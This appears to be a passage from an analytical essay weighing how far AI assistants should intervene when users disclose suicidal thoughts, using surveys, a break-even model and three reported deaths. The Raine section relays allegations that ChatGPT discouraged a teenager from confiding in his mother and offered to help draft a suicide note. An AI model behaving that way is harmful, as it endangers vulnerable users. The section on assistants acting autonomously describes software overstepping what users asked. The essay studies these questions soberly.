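Fear of intervention extends to crisis lines. NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 Spotlight* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 2,046 American adults in which 52% said they would be concerned that contacting the 988 line might bring the police, and 48% that it might lead to forced hospitalisation. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most U.S. Adults Remain Unaware of 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2023) reports an earlier survey in which 56% of people with mental health issues worried about the police, compared with 40% of other people.

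Involuntary emergency rescues are far rarer than people fear. CBS News reports data from the line's administrator suggesting that about 1% of callers get one. But people decide whether to call based on the risk they imagine. One bad experience can also make someone distrust other services. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, describes a survey in which callers who had been sent unwanted help came to distrust even hotlines that promise not to intervene without consent. One company's policy could similarly make people less open with another company's chatbot.

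### When a stricter policy prevents less harm

An intrusive policy can backfire if it stops other users from speaking (see the section on decision theory). The invented numbers below show how many would have to stop speaking for that to happen, assuming the same effectiveness as in the running case.

Suppose 1,000 users would tell an agent about their suicidal thoughts, and 100 of them would seriously harm themselves without help. Under a gentle policy, the agent alerts a contact each user has agreed to, which reduces the risk by 20% and prevents 20 cases of serious harm. Under a strict policy, the agent sends emergency services to everyone who discloses, which reduces the risk by 30% and would prevent 30 cases if all 1,000 still disclosed. But suppose 40% hear about the policy, say nothing and get no help. The agent then reaches only 600 users and prevents 18 cases, two fewer than under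 the gentle policy, even though it reduces the risk more for each user it reaches.

If *d* is the share of users who stop disclosing, the policies prevent equal harm when (1 − *d*) × *e*(strict) = *e*(gentle). The break-even share is therefore

*d*\* = 1 − *e*(gentle)/*e*(strict) = 1 − 0.2/0.3 = 1/3.

The break-even share depends on which users stop disclosing, not on the overall level of risk. If those who stop are each twice as likely to harm themselves as those who continue, the break-even share drops from 33% to 20%.

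A real company would probably impose action only on the users it thought were in most danger, but all users could hear about it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users account for 40 of the 100 expected cases. If the agent sends emergency services only to those 100 and alerts contacts for the rest, it prevents 24 cases instead of 20, and the break-even share is 17%. Including the burdens used earlier (2 for an alert and 20 for emergency services, with serious harm at 1,000) lowers the break-even share to 11%.

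It is not known whether 11% or 33% of users would stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. Multiplying the American concealment rate of 48.2% by Blanchard's 52% suggests that about a quarter of Americans with suicidal thoughts have at some point hidden them from a clinician at least partly because they feared being hospitalized. This estimate is crude because it combines two very different samples, and some of those people would have hidden their thoughts anyway, but it makes the break-even shares plausible. A company could get a better estimate by introducing an alert policy for some users before others, telling them clearly how it works, and comparing how many in each group disclose suicidal thoughts.

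### Assistants that overstep

People also object to software acting alone when much less is at stake. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, ran a field study with 305 participants and 23 everyday scenarios in which an AI assistant helped with varying degrees of initiative. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. "Soft" here seems to refer to how far the assistant goes, whereas for Feinberg it depended on whether the person's choice was voluntary. Participants resisted autonomous actions even when they did not think these reduced their autonomy, so they may have had other objections, such as doubting that the assistant would make the right choice.

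The result is a reasonable guide to how people will react when they learn that their assistant may contact others without asking, and so to whether they will confide in it, but it is a poor guide to what the assistant should do in a crisis. People can usually undo an unwanted booking, and nobody doubts their capacity to refuse one. Someone who resents an assistant changing her calendar might still want it to call her brother if her life were in danger. But an unwanted police visit is much worse than an unwanted calendar entry. To learn what people want in a crisis, researchers would need to ask those who have lived through one what they would want the assistant to do.

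### Three deaths

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court that August. In their complaint, they allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

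Repetition can lead people to treat allegations like these as fact. For example, Zuromski and colleagues state without qualification that, before a 16-year-old died in 2025, a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents and offered to write a note for him.

The two sides' accounts are partly compatible, since a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still say harmful things in between. If the flag counts are right, the system detected the risk but the response to it failed. Hundreds of flags from one teenager would justify a human review, even though a 90% score does not mean a 90% risk of suicide. ChatGPT could also have declined parts of his requests and kept urging him to tell his parents. It could not alert them, because OpenAI introduced parental alerts only after the lawsuit.

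An alert to his parents might well have helped, since they could have kept him company, made the house safer and found him treatment. According to the complaint, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. If the complaint is accurate, telling his parents would have been closer to his wishes than keeping his secret.

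Much less is known about a young woman who, NPR reported, died by suicide in 2024 after using an older version of ChatGPT as a therapist. These facts alone don't show what she had told it, whether it replied badly or whether it affected what she did. At the time, ChatGPT could talk to her and suggest help. The Trusted Contact feature might have helped if she had signed up, but it did not exist until 2026.

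The journalist Laura Reiley described a third case in the *New York Times* in August 2025. Her daughter Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, had died by suicide early that year. Months later, the family found conversations in which Sophie told a ChatGPT "therapist" about suicidal thoughts she was hiding from her human therapist. Reiley's account rests on those conversations, and no court has tested it. She wrote that the chatbot repeatedly urged Sophie to seek professional help. She argued that it made it easier for Sophie to hide how bad things were, but did not claim that it had killed her.

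About two months before she died, Sophie told her parents she was suicidal. An earlier alert might have helped by giving them more time, though they already knew during her last weeks. And if she had expected the chatbot to report her, she might have told it as little as she told her therapist. People also hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), a suicide prevention scholar recalls telling her parents in a note at 25 that she had hidden her thoughts so nobody would feel they should have stopped her.

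### Why the record is lopsided

Deaths are more visible than other outcomes because they can leave a chat log, a grieving family and sometimes a lawsuit. If a chatbot helps to prevent a death, the user may never mention it, and nobody can be sure she would otherwise have died. Harmful false alarms also mostly stay hidden, because a user who complains that the police came to her door for no reason has to explain publicly why a company thought she was suicidal. And if a user says nothing to the chatbot because she fears the police, there is no conversation to find.

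Surveys have the opposite bias. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 107 people considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, and 65 of them said it did so often or almost every time. That is some evidence of benefit, but only survivors could answer.

A count of deaths among users also can't show whether chatbots make suicide more or less common. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 died by suicide at the American rate of 0.015% a year, about 120,000 would die each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have mentioned their distress to it. If the chatbot prevented a tenth of those deaths, 108,000 would remain, many with disturbing chat logs, and the individual cases might look much the same if it had instead caused a tenth more.

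The cases still help companies find failures they can fix, such as flags that nobody acts on. But a company that based its policy only on these cases would see the deaths it might have prevented by intervening and almost none of the harm its interventions had caused, so it would tend to intervene too often.
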